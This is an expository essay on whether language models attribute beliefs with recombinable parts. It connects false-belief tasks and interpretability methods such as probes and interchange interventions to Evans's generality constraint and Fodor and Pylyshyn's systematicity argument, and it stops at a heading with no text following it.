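# Systematicity, the generality constraint and recombinable belief attributions in language models

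## What it is to attribute a belief, and how a transformer is examined

To attribute a belief is to represent that an agent believes something, whether or not the belief is true. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, give a language model (a program that continues text) the line "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red". A capable model answers "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked about the cup. Attributing beliefs is part of what psychologists call *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe, want and know.

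The attribution "Anna believes the cup is blue" has an agent position for the believer and a content position for what she believes. Either can change while the other stays the same. Replacing Anna with Ben gives "Ben believes the cup is blue", and replacing blue with green gives "Anna believes the cup is green". The content is made up of an object and a property, so the object can change too, as in "Anna believes the bowl is blue". Repainting the real cup changes none of these attributions, since what Anna believes can differ from the facts.

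Two positions with many possible fillers give many attributions. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) draws its test stories from lists of 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 states, such as holding beer. These lists allow 49,749 attributions of the form "Carla believes the cup holds coffee". A system with one reusable part for each character, object and state, and a way of combining them, covers them all with 147 parts, while a system that needs each case or a similar one in its training text covers only the cases near that text.

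Does a model that answers correctly about Anna have reusable parts for agent and content, or a stock of familiar story patterns? This question descends from Evans's generality constraint and Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematicity, which both tie the ability to think one thought to the ability to think others with the same parts. The cup text alone can't settle it because the text has only one believer, so the rule "give the colour that comes after *believes*" produces the right answer without taking Anna into account. If we add "Ben believes the cup is green", that rule fails because the answer now depends on the agent.

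### The false-belief task

The standard test of belief attribution in children is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In the best-known version, Sally hides an object and leaves, Anne moves it, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look when she comes back. As *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* explains, a child who points to the old hiding place has apparently understood that a mind can misrepresent reality. The belief has to be false because a child could answer a question about a true belief by reporting the facts. As a control, experimenters also ask where the object really is. Children typically pass at around four to four and a half, according to *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind*. The cup text has the same design in one line, with a belief, a conflicting fact and a question about each.

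Even when children pass a false-belief task, the result doesn't show how they did it. *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* (Schidelko and Rakoczy, 2025) examines the finding that children who have mastered the false-belief task start to fail control tasks in which the character's belief is true. One explanation is that four-year-olds use a simple rule that someone who saw what happened will act successfully and someone who didn't will act unsuccessfully. When there are only two hiding places, a child who expects Sally to get it wrong can name the box she will search without representing what she believes. The rival explanation is that the children do attribute beliefs but are confused by the odd control question. Both explanations account equally well for the children's success on the false-belief task.

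Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale, because their training text contains a vast number of stories, probably including many retellings of Sally and Anne. According to Steele and colleagues, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-family models solve standard false-belief tasks about as often as young children do, but Tomer Ullman found in 2023 that the models' performance collapsed after changes to the tasks that would not alter a human's answer.

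### Behavioural and representational evidence

To collect behavioural evidence, a researcher gives the model a finite set of texts and scores its answers, treating the model as a black box. Representational evidence concerns the internal states that lead from input to output, and collecting it is part of what Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call mechanistic interpretability. For belief attribution, the behavioural evidence would be correct answers across many changes of agent and content, and the representational evidence would be that those answers come from the same internal parts in new arrangements. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, connect the gap between the two kinds of evidence to the old distinction in cognitive science between performance and competence, where performance on a task is defeasible evidence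 of competence because a system can be right for the wrong reasons.

Careful behavioural design narrows the gap. Steele and colleagues tested a model with three billion parameters on questions about what one character thinks another believes. It scored 94% when the text mentioned only one colour and copying it was enough, but 28% when the text mentioned two, which is worse than guessing between them. They also randomised the order of clauses, so that a model could not appear to track beliefs by repeating the last colour mentioned. But each such control removes a shortcut that somebody has already thought of. Looking inside the model offers a more direct test, though it requires some technical machinery.

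### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network. A transformer processes text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It answers a question by continuing the text. For example, if a story implies that Anna believes the cup is blue, a model that has kept track of the story gives "blue" the highest probability after "Anna thinks the cup is".

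Each token enters as a vector, a long list of numbers, and this vector passes through a stack of *layers*. BERT, a small and early transformer, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers; larger models have many more of both. A layer adds to the vector and leaves what was there in the sum:

vector after the layer = vector before it + output of attention + output of the MLP

The MLP is a small network that processes each token separately. The running total at a token is its *residual stream*, which Barez and colleagues describe as a shared channel that the model's components use to exchange information. Because each layer adds to this total, a much later layer can still use what an early layer wrote.

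*Attention* moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. In the models at issue here, a head computes a *query* from the vector at the current token, and a *key* and a *value* from the vectors at that token and each one before it. The better the query matches a key, as measured by their dot product, the more weight that key's token gets. The head then adds the weighted sum of the values to the current token's stream. It thus retrieves information, carried by the values, from earlier in the text, drawing most on the tokens whose keys best match the query.

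Attention can only draw on the current and earlier tokens, and "Anna" comes before "blue", so the vector at "Anna" cannot contain anything about what she believes. The vector at "blue" can contain information about both Anna and the cup. The pairing of Anna with blue must therefore be stored at "blue" or a later token, or the model must form it when it reaches the question that follows.

### What a probe shows

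The simplest way to look for such information is a *linear probe*, a small classifier that takes the vector at one token and layer and predicts some property from a weighted sum of its numbers. To look for Anna's belief, a researcher would run the model on a few thousand texts, save the vector at the last token of each, and train the probe to predict the believed colour. If the probe predicts well on texts it was not trained on, the vector contains information about that colour. As a check, Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well as the first, the first probe's success may come from its flexibility and be weak evidence about the model.

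Even if a probe can accurately decode information from a model's internal state, the model may not use that information. The information may be left over from earlier processing and have no effect on later steps. Millière and Buckner therefore set two conditions for calling an internal state a representation of something. The state must carry information about the thing, which a probe can test, and the information must guide what the system does, which takes an intervention to test. Their example is grammatical number. A vector meets the first condition if a probe can read "singular" or "plural" off it. If removing the number information makes the model produce verbs that no longer agree with their subjects, that is evidence for the second.

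The gap also appears in work on belief. Steele and colleagues trained a probe on the vector at a colour word in one seven-billion-parameter model. The probe classified with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the clause about belief or the clause about reality, but the part of that vector which controls the answer does not select between the two.

### One swap, step by step

An *interchange intervention* tests for use by copying internal activity from one run of a model into another. It needs two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. On the cup example it goes like this:

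1. Run the model on the source, "Anna believes the cup is red. Anna thinks the cup is", and save the vector at the last token at some chosen layer. Left alone, the model answers red.
2. Run it on the base, "Anna believes the cup is blue. Anna thinks the cup is". Left alone, it answers blue.
3. Run the base again, and at the same token and layer overwrite part of the vector with the corresponding part from the source. Let the remaining layers compute as usual.
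4. Read the answer.

If the answer is now red, the copied part carries the believed colour and the model uses it. Steele and colleagues present this swap as a small version of their experiment, and the answer does change to red. The amount copied matters because the entire vector at the last token of the last layer fixes the next word. Copying all of it would change blue to red in any model, and we would learn nothing. The informative result is that copying a small part is enough to change the answer, while copying a random part of the same size is not.

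This swap changes only the content position, since Anna is the believer in both runs. Testing the agent position requires a different pair. Suppose the base is "Anna believes the cup is blue. Ben believes the cup is green", with a question about Anna, and the source is "Carl believes the bowl is red. Dora believes the bowl is yellow", with a question about Dora. The researcher copies an activation from the last token of the source run into the base run. If it carries the colour of the answer, the base run will produce yellow. If it carries something like "the second believer", the base run will produce green. Neither run gives that answer by itself, so it is hard to explain as leakage from the source. If the activation carries Dora's name, no colour is right, because the base text contains no belief of hers. Prakash and colleagues build some of their pairs on this principle, using drinks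 instead of colours.

In general, the researcher writes the hypothesis as a small program with named variables, such as *who is the question about* and *what does that agent believe*. The researcher runs the program on one input, but replaces a variable's value with the one it has on a second input, and this gives a predicted answer. Making the same swap in the matching part of the model's activity gives the actual answer. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of input pairs on which the two answers agree. It depends on which places in the model the researcher matched to the variables, so a low score may mean only that the researcher looked in the wrong place.

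### Finding the right part to swap

The obvious places to look are individual neurons, the single numbers in a vector, and these often mislead. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show why with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons compute

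h₁ = 0.94·x₁ − 0.34·x₂  
h₂ = 0.34·x₁ + 0.94·x₂

and it answers yes if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. It is right on all four inputs. The hypothesis is that h₁ stores the first input and h₂ the second. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Copying h₁ from the source ought to turn the answer from no to yes. But h₁ in the source is 0.60 and h₂ in the base is 0.94, which makes 1.54, and the answer stays no. A network with flawless behaviour has failed the test.

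The structure is spread across both neurons. Rotating the pair (h₁, h₂) by 20 degrees gives new coordinates that are exactly x₁ and x₂. If we then swap the first coordinate and rotate back, the hidden neurons hold 0.60 and 1.28. The sum is 1.88, so the answer is yes, as the hypothesis predicts.

*Distributed alignment search* searches for such a rotation automatically. The researcher supplies many base and source pairs with their predicted answers, and the method adjusts a rotation by gradient descent so that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates produces those answers as often as possible. The model's weights stay fixed. The swapped coordinates span a *subspace*, a small part of the full vector space. Prakash and colleagues pursue the same goal with a related method that selects directions from a ready-made set.

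A search this flexible can find things that aren't there. Geiger and colleagues tried it on untrained networks with random weights, which answer at chance. The search could not raise the accuracy in small networks, but it could once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. Barez and colleagues discuss a result by Denis Sutter and colleagues that even a random network can pass for an implementation of the hypothesis if a complicated enough transformation replaces the rotation. Steele and colleagues therefore keep the transformation linear, score it on items not used in the search, and measure every effect against a random subspace. These are arguably the minimum precautions that readers of such scores should look for.

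High accuracy also doesn't show how the subspace is structured. Geiger and colleagues found a subspace in BERT that behaved perfectly as a record of whether one word entails another, as "taxi" entails "car". A second search split it almost perfectly into a record of the first word and a record of the second, so it encoded the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them. A subspace that controls an answer about Anna could likewise hold one inseparable record of Anna-believing-blue, or separate parts for Anna and blue. Distinguishing these possibilities requires swapping the agent while keeping the content, and swapping the content while keeping the agent.

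## Evans's generality constraint

Gareth Evans gave the idea that thoughts have reusable parts its best-known form, the *generality constraint*, in *The Varieties of Reference*, published posthumously in 1982. If someone "can be credited with the thought that a is F", Evans wrote, that person must also have "the conceptual resources for entertaining the thought that a is G", for every property G that the person has a conception of. Here a stands for an individual and F for a property. For example, anyone who can think that John is happy, and who knows what it is to be tall, can also think that John is tall.

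That sentence varies only the property. In a footnote, Evans also varied the individual, describing the thought that a is F as the point where two series of thoughts cross. In one series the individual changes (a is F, b is F, c is F), and in the other the property changes (a is F, a is G, a is H).

The two series form a grid in which each row is an individual, each column is a property and each cell is a thought. A thinker who can think the thought in one cell can also think the others in its row and column. Applying the constraint again to each of those thoughts covers the whole grid. For example, a thinker can go from "John is happy" to "John is tall", and from there to "Harry is tall". Someone who has concepts of 20 people and 30 properties, and who can think one of these thoughts, can therefore think all 600.

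The size of the grid depends on which concepts the thinker has. A person who has never heard of prime numbers doesn't violate the constraint by being unable to think that seven is prime. Evans wrote of properties, but Clapp and Duhau point out in *Varieties of the generality constraint* that he must have meant the thinker's concepts of them, since thoughts are combinations of concepts. One thing can therefore take up two rows if the thinker has two concepts of it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of the ancient Babylonian astronomers, who had two concepts of Venus without realising that both were of the same planet.

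### Why an ability has to be general

If someone thinks that John is happy and then thinks the same of Harry, her two thoughts are partly alike. Evans preferred to explain this by saying that a person who thinks both thoughts uses the same ability twice, rather than by saying that both thoughts contain the same mental symbol for happiness. He took concepts to be abilities, and thinking a thought to be using several of them together. For example, thinking that John is happy takes an ability to think of John and an ability to think of someone as happy.

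To know what it is to be happy is to know what it is for someone or other to be happy, and John is only one of the people who might be. Suppose a woman can think that John is happy and can think about Harry, but can't even wonder whether Harry is happy. She may have some inner state that comes and goes with John's moods, but we would have no reason to divide that state into a part about John and a part about happiness, and so no reason to credit her with the concept of being happy.

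Evans made this claim about thoughts, not sentences, which he allowed could lack structure. For example, two friends might agree that a red flag in the window means that John is happy. No part of the flag stands for John, but anyone who understands it still has to think of John and think of him as happy. Evans took this to be part of what thinking is, so he could assert it before looking at any evidence about how people think. Jerry Fodor later treated much the same idea as an observed fact that needed explaining.

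Few cognitive scientists now share Evans's view of concepts. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they usually take concepts to be mental representations, physical items in the brain that refer to things in the world. But many still require that a concept combine freely with others, and they cite Evans for it. They need some other reason for this constraint, since they don't share the view of concepts that first supported it.

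### Strawson on the range of a predicate

Evans's teacher, P. F. Strawson, had argued for something similar in *Individuals* (1959). He held that a predicate comes with a range of distinguishable individuals to whom it can be meaningfully applied, whether or not it is true of them. "Is tall" can be meaningfully applied to Harry even if Harry is short. Strawson used this point to argue against the view, held by many philosophers, that each of us learns what pain or depression is from our own case and only then wonders whether other people have it too. He replied that if "is depressed" is a predicate at all, its range already includes other people. A person who can think "I am depressed" must therefore be able to think the same of someone else.

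That is one column of Evans's grid, with the thinker as one of the individuals. But Strawson and Evans explained the structure of thought in opposite directions. Lievers, in *The Structure of Thoughts*, describes how Strawson derived it from the structure of the sentences people use to express their thoughts. One part of the sentence picks out a particular thing, another gives a general concept, and the sentence also assigns the concept to the thing. Evans started with thoughts and used their structure to explain the sentences, so he couldn't cite grammar as his reason for believing that thoughts have parts.

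### Two attempts at a proof

Evans looked for a reason for the generality constraint in how people single out objects. He held that for every kind of object, there is a basic way in which one object of that kind differs from all others. Grush lists examples in *Introduction*, a survey of Evans's work. A number differs from other numbers by its place in the ordering, and a chess position by the arrangement of the pieces. A physical object differs by its location together with its kind. The kind is needed because a statue and the clay it consists of are in the same place. To think of an object in this basic way is to have what Evans called a *fundamental Idea* of it.

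Let δ be any fundamental Idea. Evans then split the knowledge of what it would be for "a is F" to be true into two pieces:

- knowing what it would be for δ to be a
- knowing what it would be for δ to be F

On Evans's account, thinking that John is happy means knowing what it would be for the person at a certain place to be John, and what it would be for the person at that place to be happy. The knowledge about being happy doesn't involve John, so the thinker can combine it with knowledge of what it would be for the person at some place to be Harry, and think that Harry is happy.

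Lievers thinks this requires too much of ordinary thinkers. He draws on the philosopher John Campbell, who argues that we can pick out and track a thing just by attending to it, without knowing what sort of thing it is. Someone who sees a shape moving in the long grass can wonder whether it is dangerous before knowing what it is. If that is a structured thought, its structure can't depend on a fundamental Idea.

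Christopher Peacocke also found Evans's theory of identity questionable, and in *A Study of Concepts* (1992) he proposed a proof that doesn't use it. He began from the premise that to possess a concept is to know what it is for something to be the thing the concept stands for. A thinker who can think that a is F knows this about both a and F, and she understands what combining the two signifies. If she also has the concept b, she knows what it is for something to be what b stands for. She then has everything she needs to know what it would be for "b is F" to be true, and so she can think it. The argument works equally well for people, numbers and moments in time. Lievers complains that it is too abstract, because it treats perception, where our thoughts about objects start, as an afterthought. He would rather say that thoughts have this structure because reality does, since the world contains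 objects that have properties.

Both proofs seem to show that a thinker with fully general concepts can recombine them. They don't rule out a creature that grasps F for some objects but not others. Peacocke's premise already excludes such a creature, because knowing what F stands for, in his sense, means knowing it for any object. Anyone who believes that animals think with more limited concepts will reject the premise. Imogen Dickie has also objected to the existing arguments for the full constraint, and has given a new argument for a weaker one. Her version requires that someone who can think that a is F be able to replace a and F with others from "some reasonable range".

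### Three things left open

It is unclear what a reasonable range would be, and the full constraint leaves similar questions open. Clapp and Duhau argue that Evans gave a template for many different principles, and that three matters must be settled before anyone can tell whether the constraint is true.

One question is what kind of ability the constraint requires. A man who is half asleep may be unable to follow a thought about Harry right now, though he could if he woke up. Someone else might be able to think it only after years of study, or with a different brain. If having the resources for a thought means one would think it under certain conditions, we need to know which conditions count and how much they may differ from the actual ones.

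We also have to know what it is to entertain a thought. It could be as little as recognising that the thought is well formed, or it could be knowing what would make it true, or being able to find out whether it is true. The last two differ in ordinary cases. Most of us know what would make it true that Caesar sneezed on his tenth birthday, but nobody can find out whether he did.

The remaining question is which substitutions the thinker must be able to make, and how many. Clapp and Duhau treat these as a single choice because the answers depend on each other. A philosopher who requires every substitution in the range will want to exclude the difficult ones, while one who requires only a single substitution has no reason to exclude any.

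| | A weak setting | A strong setting |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The thinker would manage it in some possible circumstances | The thinker can do it now |
| Entertaining | Recognising that the thought is well formed | Knowing what would make it true |
| Substitutions | At least one | Every grammatical one |

If every part of the generality constraint is read in its strongest form, people fail to meet it. Clapp and Duhau illustrate this with an example adapted from John Searle. Most of us know roughly what would make it true that Obama passed the health care bill. Under the strongest reading, we would then also have to know, here and now, what would make it true that the health care bill passed Obama. We can see that this sentence is grammatical, and we might be able to invent a story in which somebody would use it, but without such a story we don't know what would make it true. The strongest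 reading would therefore imply that we can't really think that Obama passed the bill, which is absurd.

No thinker could fail the weakest version of the generality constraint. It requires a thinker to manage only one substitution instance of a thought, and Clapp and Duhau count every thought as a substitution instance of itself, so thinking the original thought is enough. Even a creature with a single thought that had no recombinable parts would pass. If we required the substitution instance to be a different thought, two thoughts would be enough, and the creature would only have to recognise them as well formed in some possible circumstances.

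The useful versions of the constraint are of intermediate strength, and they trade the range of recombinations against how much entertaining a thought requires. People can plausibly recognise every grammatical recombination of their concepts as well formed, and plausibly know what would make many of them true. Evans himself chose a demanding sense of entertaining a thought, which required knowing what it would be for the thought to be true. The philosopher Charles Travis has objected that ordinary people don't satisfy the constraint on that reading. Evans softened it by narrowing the range of substitutions and by conceding that actual thinkers might fall short.

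### "Caesar is prime"

In another footnote, Evans limited the constraint to predicates that are appropriate to the category of the subject. Someone who can think that two is prime, and can think about Caesar, need not be able to think that Caesar is prime. The idea of a category mistake comes from Gilbert Ryle, who used such mistakes to sort things into basic kinds. "Gilbert Ryle is in bed" makes sense and "Saturday is in bed" doesn't, so a person and a day must belong to different categories.

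The proviso is easiest to defend if category mistakes are meaningless, because then there is no thought that Caesar is prime, and nobody can be faulted for not thinking it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes*, the view that they are meaningless was orthodox in the 1940s and 1950s and still has considerable support. W. V. Quine dismissed it as "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences".

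The arguments on Quine's side are fairly strong. "The thing I am thinking about is green" is meaningful if I am thinking about a pen. The words and grammar are the same if I am thinking about the number two, and it is hard to see how a change in what I am thinking about could make the sentence meaningless. "John said that the number two is green" also makes sense as a report, which would be odd if "the number two is green" meant nothing.

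The way meanings combine poses another difficulty for the restriction. Suppose a theory of meaning assigns an object o to each name, and to each predicate a function f that takes an object and returns true or false. "This desk is green" then means that f(o) = true. Once the theory has an object for "two" and a function for "is green", it assigns a meaning to "Two is green", whether or not anyone intended it to. Defenders of the restriction can reply that a sentence gets its meaning from its parts only if it has a meaning, and that some combinations don't have one. But they then need a procedure that assigns meanings to all the sensible sentences and no others.

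Elisabeth Camp defends the constraint without any category restriction. One of her arguments is from metaphor. A critic who calls a poem pregnant makes a category mistake, but readers understand the remark because they can work out what would follow if a poem were pregnant. One possible reply is that readers reinterpret only the word "pregnant" and never need a literal meaning for the whole sentence. Camp answers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that many metaphors aren't category mistakes. "Anchorage is a cold city" is literally true, and can also be a remark about its people. If readers never use the literal meaning of the whole sentence, they ignore something that would help them understand the metaphor. If they use it for Anchorage but not for the poem, then metaphor works in two different ways for no apparent reason.

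It is also unclear where the boundaries between categories lie. Hebrew has a verb for picking grapes and no other fruit, and another for putting on socks and no other clothing. Saying in Hebrew that someone is grape-picking dates is odd in the same way as saying that the number two is blue. If boundaries this fine counted, one could explain away almost any failure to recombine as a category mistake. But many substitutions don't depend on how this dispute is settled. John and Harry are both people, so whatever makes sense when said of John also makes sense when said of Harry, and the same is true when one person replaces another as the holder of a belief.

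### How many recombinations are enough?

Even within this narrower range, Evans hesitated to require every substitution. Shortly after stating the constraint, he allowed that it might be "an ideal, to which our actual system of thoughts only approximately conforms". Clapp and Duhau take this to mean that someone can have the thought that a is F while being able to make only some of the substitutions. Richard Heck put a similar allowance into the principle itself by saying that a thinker who can entertain two thoughts will *typically* be able to entertain those formed by exchanging their parts.

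Once "every" has become "some", much simpler minds might qualify. Carruthers (2009), in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, argues that some invertebrates do, and that the versions of the constraint worth keeping support the claim that they have concepts. His main example is the honeybee, which navigates by the sun outside the hive and by gravity and smell in the dark inside it. Perhaps a bee can think that there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive, and also that the brood chamber is above it, but not that there is nectar 200 metres north of the brood chamber, because it cannot combine the two kinds of spatial information.

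Carruthers compares two versions of the constraint. In the strong version, a creature that can think that a is F must be able to combine a and F with all the other concepts it could have. Bees apparently fail this test, and he suspects that most or all other non-human animals would too. In the weak version, which he accepts, the creature only has to be able to combine a with some other property and F with some other individual. He thinks that is enough to show that the thought has parts.

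There is evidence that bees can do this much. In *Invertebrate Minds*, Carruthers describes an experiment in which Randolf Menzel and colleagues caught bees that were about to fly to a feeder, released them at random places some distance from the hive, and tracked them by radar. The bees first flew in the direction they would have taken from the hive, then flew in loops, and then headed straight for the hive, or for the feeder and then the hive. To do this, a bee has to work out a new course to either of two goals from whatever landmark it comes across, which looks like recombination on a small scale.

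But people can do far more than that. Carruthers attributes the full generality of our thought to creative supposition, which first appears when children pretend, for example, that a banana is a telephone. We can suppose anything we have the concepts for and then reason about what would follow. He argues that this capacity evolved late, in creatures that already had beliefs and made plans, so it can't be what makes a creature a thinker. On this view, bees think in broadly the same sense as we do, though less freely.

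A follower of Evans could accept most of this account, because Evans asked whether a thinker has the resources for a thought, while Carruthers's account is about what leads people to form unusual thoughts. A person with no imagination might never suppose that a banana is a telephone, yet understand the idea immediately when someone else suggests it. But if Carruthers is right about how the bee navigates, no prompting would enable it to think about nectar north of the brood chamber.

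Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, objects that the weak version is too weak. He imagines a *module*, a specialised and mostly isolated part of the mind, whose innate wiring lets it combine a handful of concepts in a few fixed ways. The module would satisfy the weak version, but it could never use its concepts outside the roles they were built for. He also imagines a bee with one module for flowers and another for navigation, each with its own way of representing yellow. The bee can think that the flower is yellow and that the hive is yellow, but it uses a different capacity each time, so by Evans's standard the two thoughts do not share a single concept of yellow.

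The example of the two yellows seems to me the more serious problem for Carruthers, because it concerns the purpose of the constraint. Evans cared about whether a creature uses the same ability in every combination, and counting combinations can't settle that. A creature with two yellows might produce every thought in the grid and still not have the kind of structure Evans described. The example doesn't show that real bees are like this. Aguilera Dreyse made up the colour modules, and his reason for treating their capacities as distinct is the general idea that modules are like separate organs.

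Clapp and Duhau deny that the bee fails even the strong version. They argue that the constraint covers only grammatical combinations, and that what is grammatical depends on the system of representation. If a bee has one system for outside the hive and another for inside, then "nectar 200 metres north of the brood chamber" isn't a sentence of either, and the bee's inability to think it doesn't violate the constraint. This is a fair reply to the argument as Carruthers states it. But if we may posit a new system wherever two concepts won't combine, no creature can fail the constraint. To keep it from becoming trivial, we need a way to tell systems apart that doesn't rely on which combinations the creature can manage.

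### Thinking of what isn't there

Camp argues that conceptual thought requires the ability to form recombined thoughts independently of the stimulus present. On her view, it isn't enough for a creature to manage every combination if it can think that the hive is yellow only on seeing a yellow hive, and that the flower is red only on seeing a red flower. Clapp and Duhau note that, in terms of the three settings, she is proposing a stronger kind of ability.

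Aguilera Dreyse's modules show what it would be like to lack this independence. If a bee's concept of wax-odour belongs to the module for inside the hive and its concept of blue to the module for outside, it can think that the hive smells of wax only while it is in the hive, and that the hive is blue only while it is out. Real bees do somewhat better. A returning forager dances in the dark to indicate where it found food, which is by then out of sight. The angle of the dance gives the direction relative to the sun, and the number of waggles gives the distance. Carruthers reports that when the dances indicated a boat in the middle of a lake, none of the bees that received the message flew to it, though many flew to an equally distant site on the shore. So a bee can apparently represent food it doesn't perceive without going straight to it, but it still needs a recent trip or another bee's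 dance to prompt the representation. How much independence Camp's condition requires is again a question of degree.

Even unrestricted recombination isn't sufficient for thought. An abacus with three rods, each of which can show any digit from 0 to 9, has 1,000 settings. Any digit can go on any rod, and the amount a 7 adds to the total depends only on which rod it is on. Few thinkers can recombine their concepts this completely, but an abacus doesn't think, and somebody has to move its beads.

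Evans claimed that a thinker's thoughts must recombine, not that anything that recombines is a thinker, so the abacus is not a counterexample to his claim. The example does matter to philosophers such as Carruthers and Camp, who use the constraint to decide which creatures have concepts. They have a reason to deny that a creature has concepts if it can't recombine at all, but they need to know more before concluding that a creature that can recombine has them, including what triggers the recombinations and whether the creature can use them for anything.

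## Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematicity

Unlike Evans, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn took it as an observed fact that thoughts recombine, and asked what kind of machinery makes this happen. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), they argued that the machinery has to work with symbols, and that a neural network can produce thought only by acting as a symbol system.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against *connectionism*, the programme of modelling the mind with networks of simple units. Each unit adds up the activity it receives and passes on a result through weighted connections, and the network learns by adjusting the weights. Transformers belong to this family but are much larger. Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the older *classical* view that thinking consists of operations on symbols, as in a conventional computer.

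Classicists and connectionists agreed that minds contain states that represent things, but disagreed about whether those states have parts. On the classical view, the state that represents John's loving the girl contains a symbol for John, one for loving and one for the girl, and mental processes respond to how these symbols are combined. In the simplest networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised, a single node represents the whole thought. The node has no parts that represent John, loving or the girl, even if a diagram labels it "John loves the girl".

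The argument has four premises:

1. Thought is systematic. For example, people who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This is a law about minds and no coincidence, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. Symbols with parts explain it by default.
4. Networks don't explain it, unless they implement symbols with parts.

If all four are true, the mind is a classical system, even if the brain that runs it is a network.

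### Phrase books and punctate minds

Fodor and Pylyshyn introduce systematicity through language. A tourist who memorises a phrase book can learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without learning how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers may not know every word, such as "deciduous conifer", but any of them who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". If understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses, as most psychologists assume, then anyone who can think one of these thoughts can also think the other.

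An older argument for symbols with parts, which goes back to Noam Chomsky, starts from the claim that people can in principle understand infinitely many sentences. Connectionists could reject that claim because nobody ever actually does so. The argument from systematicity doesn't depend on it, since it can be made with just two sentences, "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John".

A mind that could think one thought but not its recombinations would be *punctate*. Fodor and Pylyshyn caricature such a mind as one that can think only 74 unrelated thoughts. They held that no such minds exist, even among animals without language. A punctate animal might learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, yet be unable to learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger. They allowed that whether animals are like this is an empirical question, and bet that they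 rarely are. If Carruthers is right that a bee can't combine its two kinds of spatial information, bees are at least a partial exception.

Inference seems to be systematic too. People who infer "John went to the store" from "John and Mary went to the store" also infer it from "John, Mary and Susan went to the store." But a network could have a separate node for each premise and connect only one of them to the conclusion. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that the network's architecture allows even arbitrary restrictions on which premises lead to the inference.

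Shared parts can explain any of this only if they mean the same thing each time. If turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, it follows that turtles are slower than Ferraris, but only if "slower than" has the same meaning in all three claims. Parts don't keep their usual meanings in idioms, so knowing what kicking and buckets are doesn't help anyone understand "kicked the bucket".

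### What "by default" means

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, explain the advantage of classical symbol systems with the sentence "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". Such a system represents it as I(a, b, c), with a symbol for each person, a symbol for introducing, and a rule for combining them. The rule doesn't restrict who goes in which place, so it also produces I(b, a, c), in which Bill introduces Ann. A designer could build a punctate system, which represents I(a, b, c) but not I(b, a, c), by using a rule that allows only Ann in the first place. Such a system is possible but contrived, because its rule is more complicated and there would have to be a reason for the restriction.

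If aRb is the thought that a stands in some relation R to b, a network can have a node for aRb and none for bRa, or it can have both. Avoiding such gaps takes extra work. A connectionist could choose to build only networks that have both nodes, but Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know what mechanism would ensure that naturally occurring minds have both.

Breaking the thought into smaller features doesn't by itself explain systematicity. One proposal of the time used features such as John-as-lover and girl-as-loved. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that if these features have no parts of their own, John-as-lover is no more closely related to John-as-loved than to any other feature, and a network could have one without the other.

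This leaves connectionists with a dilemma, because networks that lack symbols with parts can't explain systematicity, and networks that have them explain it only by implementing the classical theory that connectionism was supposed to replace. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to networks as an account of how the brain runs a symbol system. They compared this to building molecular models of rocks, which would not be a new theory of geology. Connectionists could also give symbols parts and keep the processes associative, but it would then be hard to explain why people's inferences make sense. Or they could limit their theory to the parts of the mind that draw statistical inferences.

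### A complete list that explains nothing

A network can have every node it needs, so it can behave systematically without any symbols. Goodale and Mascarenhas use a language with exactly four sentences (aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, where a is Ann, b is Bill and R is "sees") to show why this doesn't answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. A speaker could store the four sentences in a lookup table with their meanings and understand every recombination without error. A table is probably even the most efficient method for such a small language.

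Now suppose that every speaker we meet has all four sentences. The table doesn't explain this, because we could delete bRa from it and the other three entries would work as before. We would therefore expect to meet some speakers with only two or three sentences. A speaker with separate symbols for a, b and R, and one rule for combining them, can't lose bRa alone. If she loses b, she loses three sentences and keeps only aRa. Separate symbols therefore explain the pattern, even though a speaker with the table can say exactly the same things.

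*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar, earlier example from Evans. Ten names and ten predicates make 100 sentences. One speaker might understand them through a list of 100 separate entries, and another through their 20 parts. To tell the speakers apart, Evans proposed introducing a new name, z, in a single sentence, Fz. The speaker who uses the parts can then also understand the other nine sentences about z, while the speaker who uses the list understands only Fz.

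Some critics suggested that evolution could explain systematicity. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, considers an insect-like creature that can think only four things: that warm food, cold food, warm water or cold water is near. Natural selection might have given it an innate node for each thought. He doubts that this works for people, who have vast numbers of thoughts that differ from person to person and are unlikely to all be innate. Evolution might have given us a general way of combining parts, but then the parts would explain the systematicity, as Fodor and Pylyshyn said.

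### A condition and a fact

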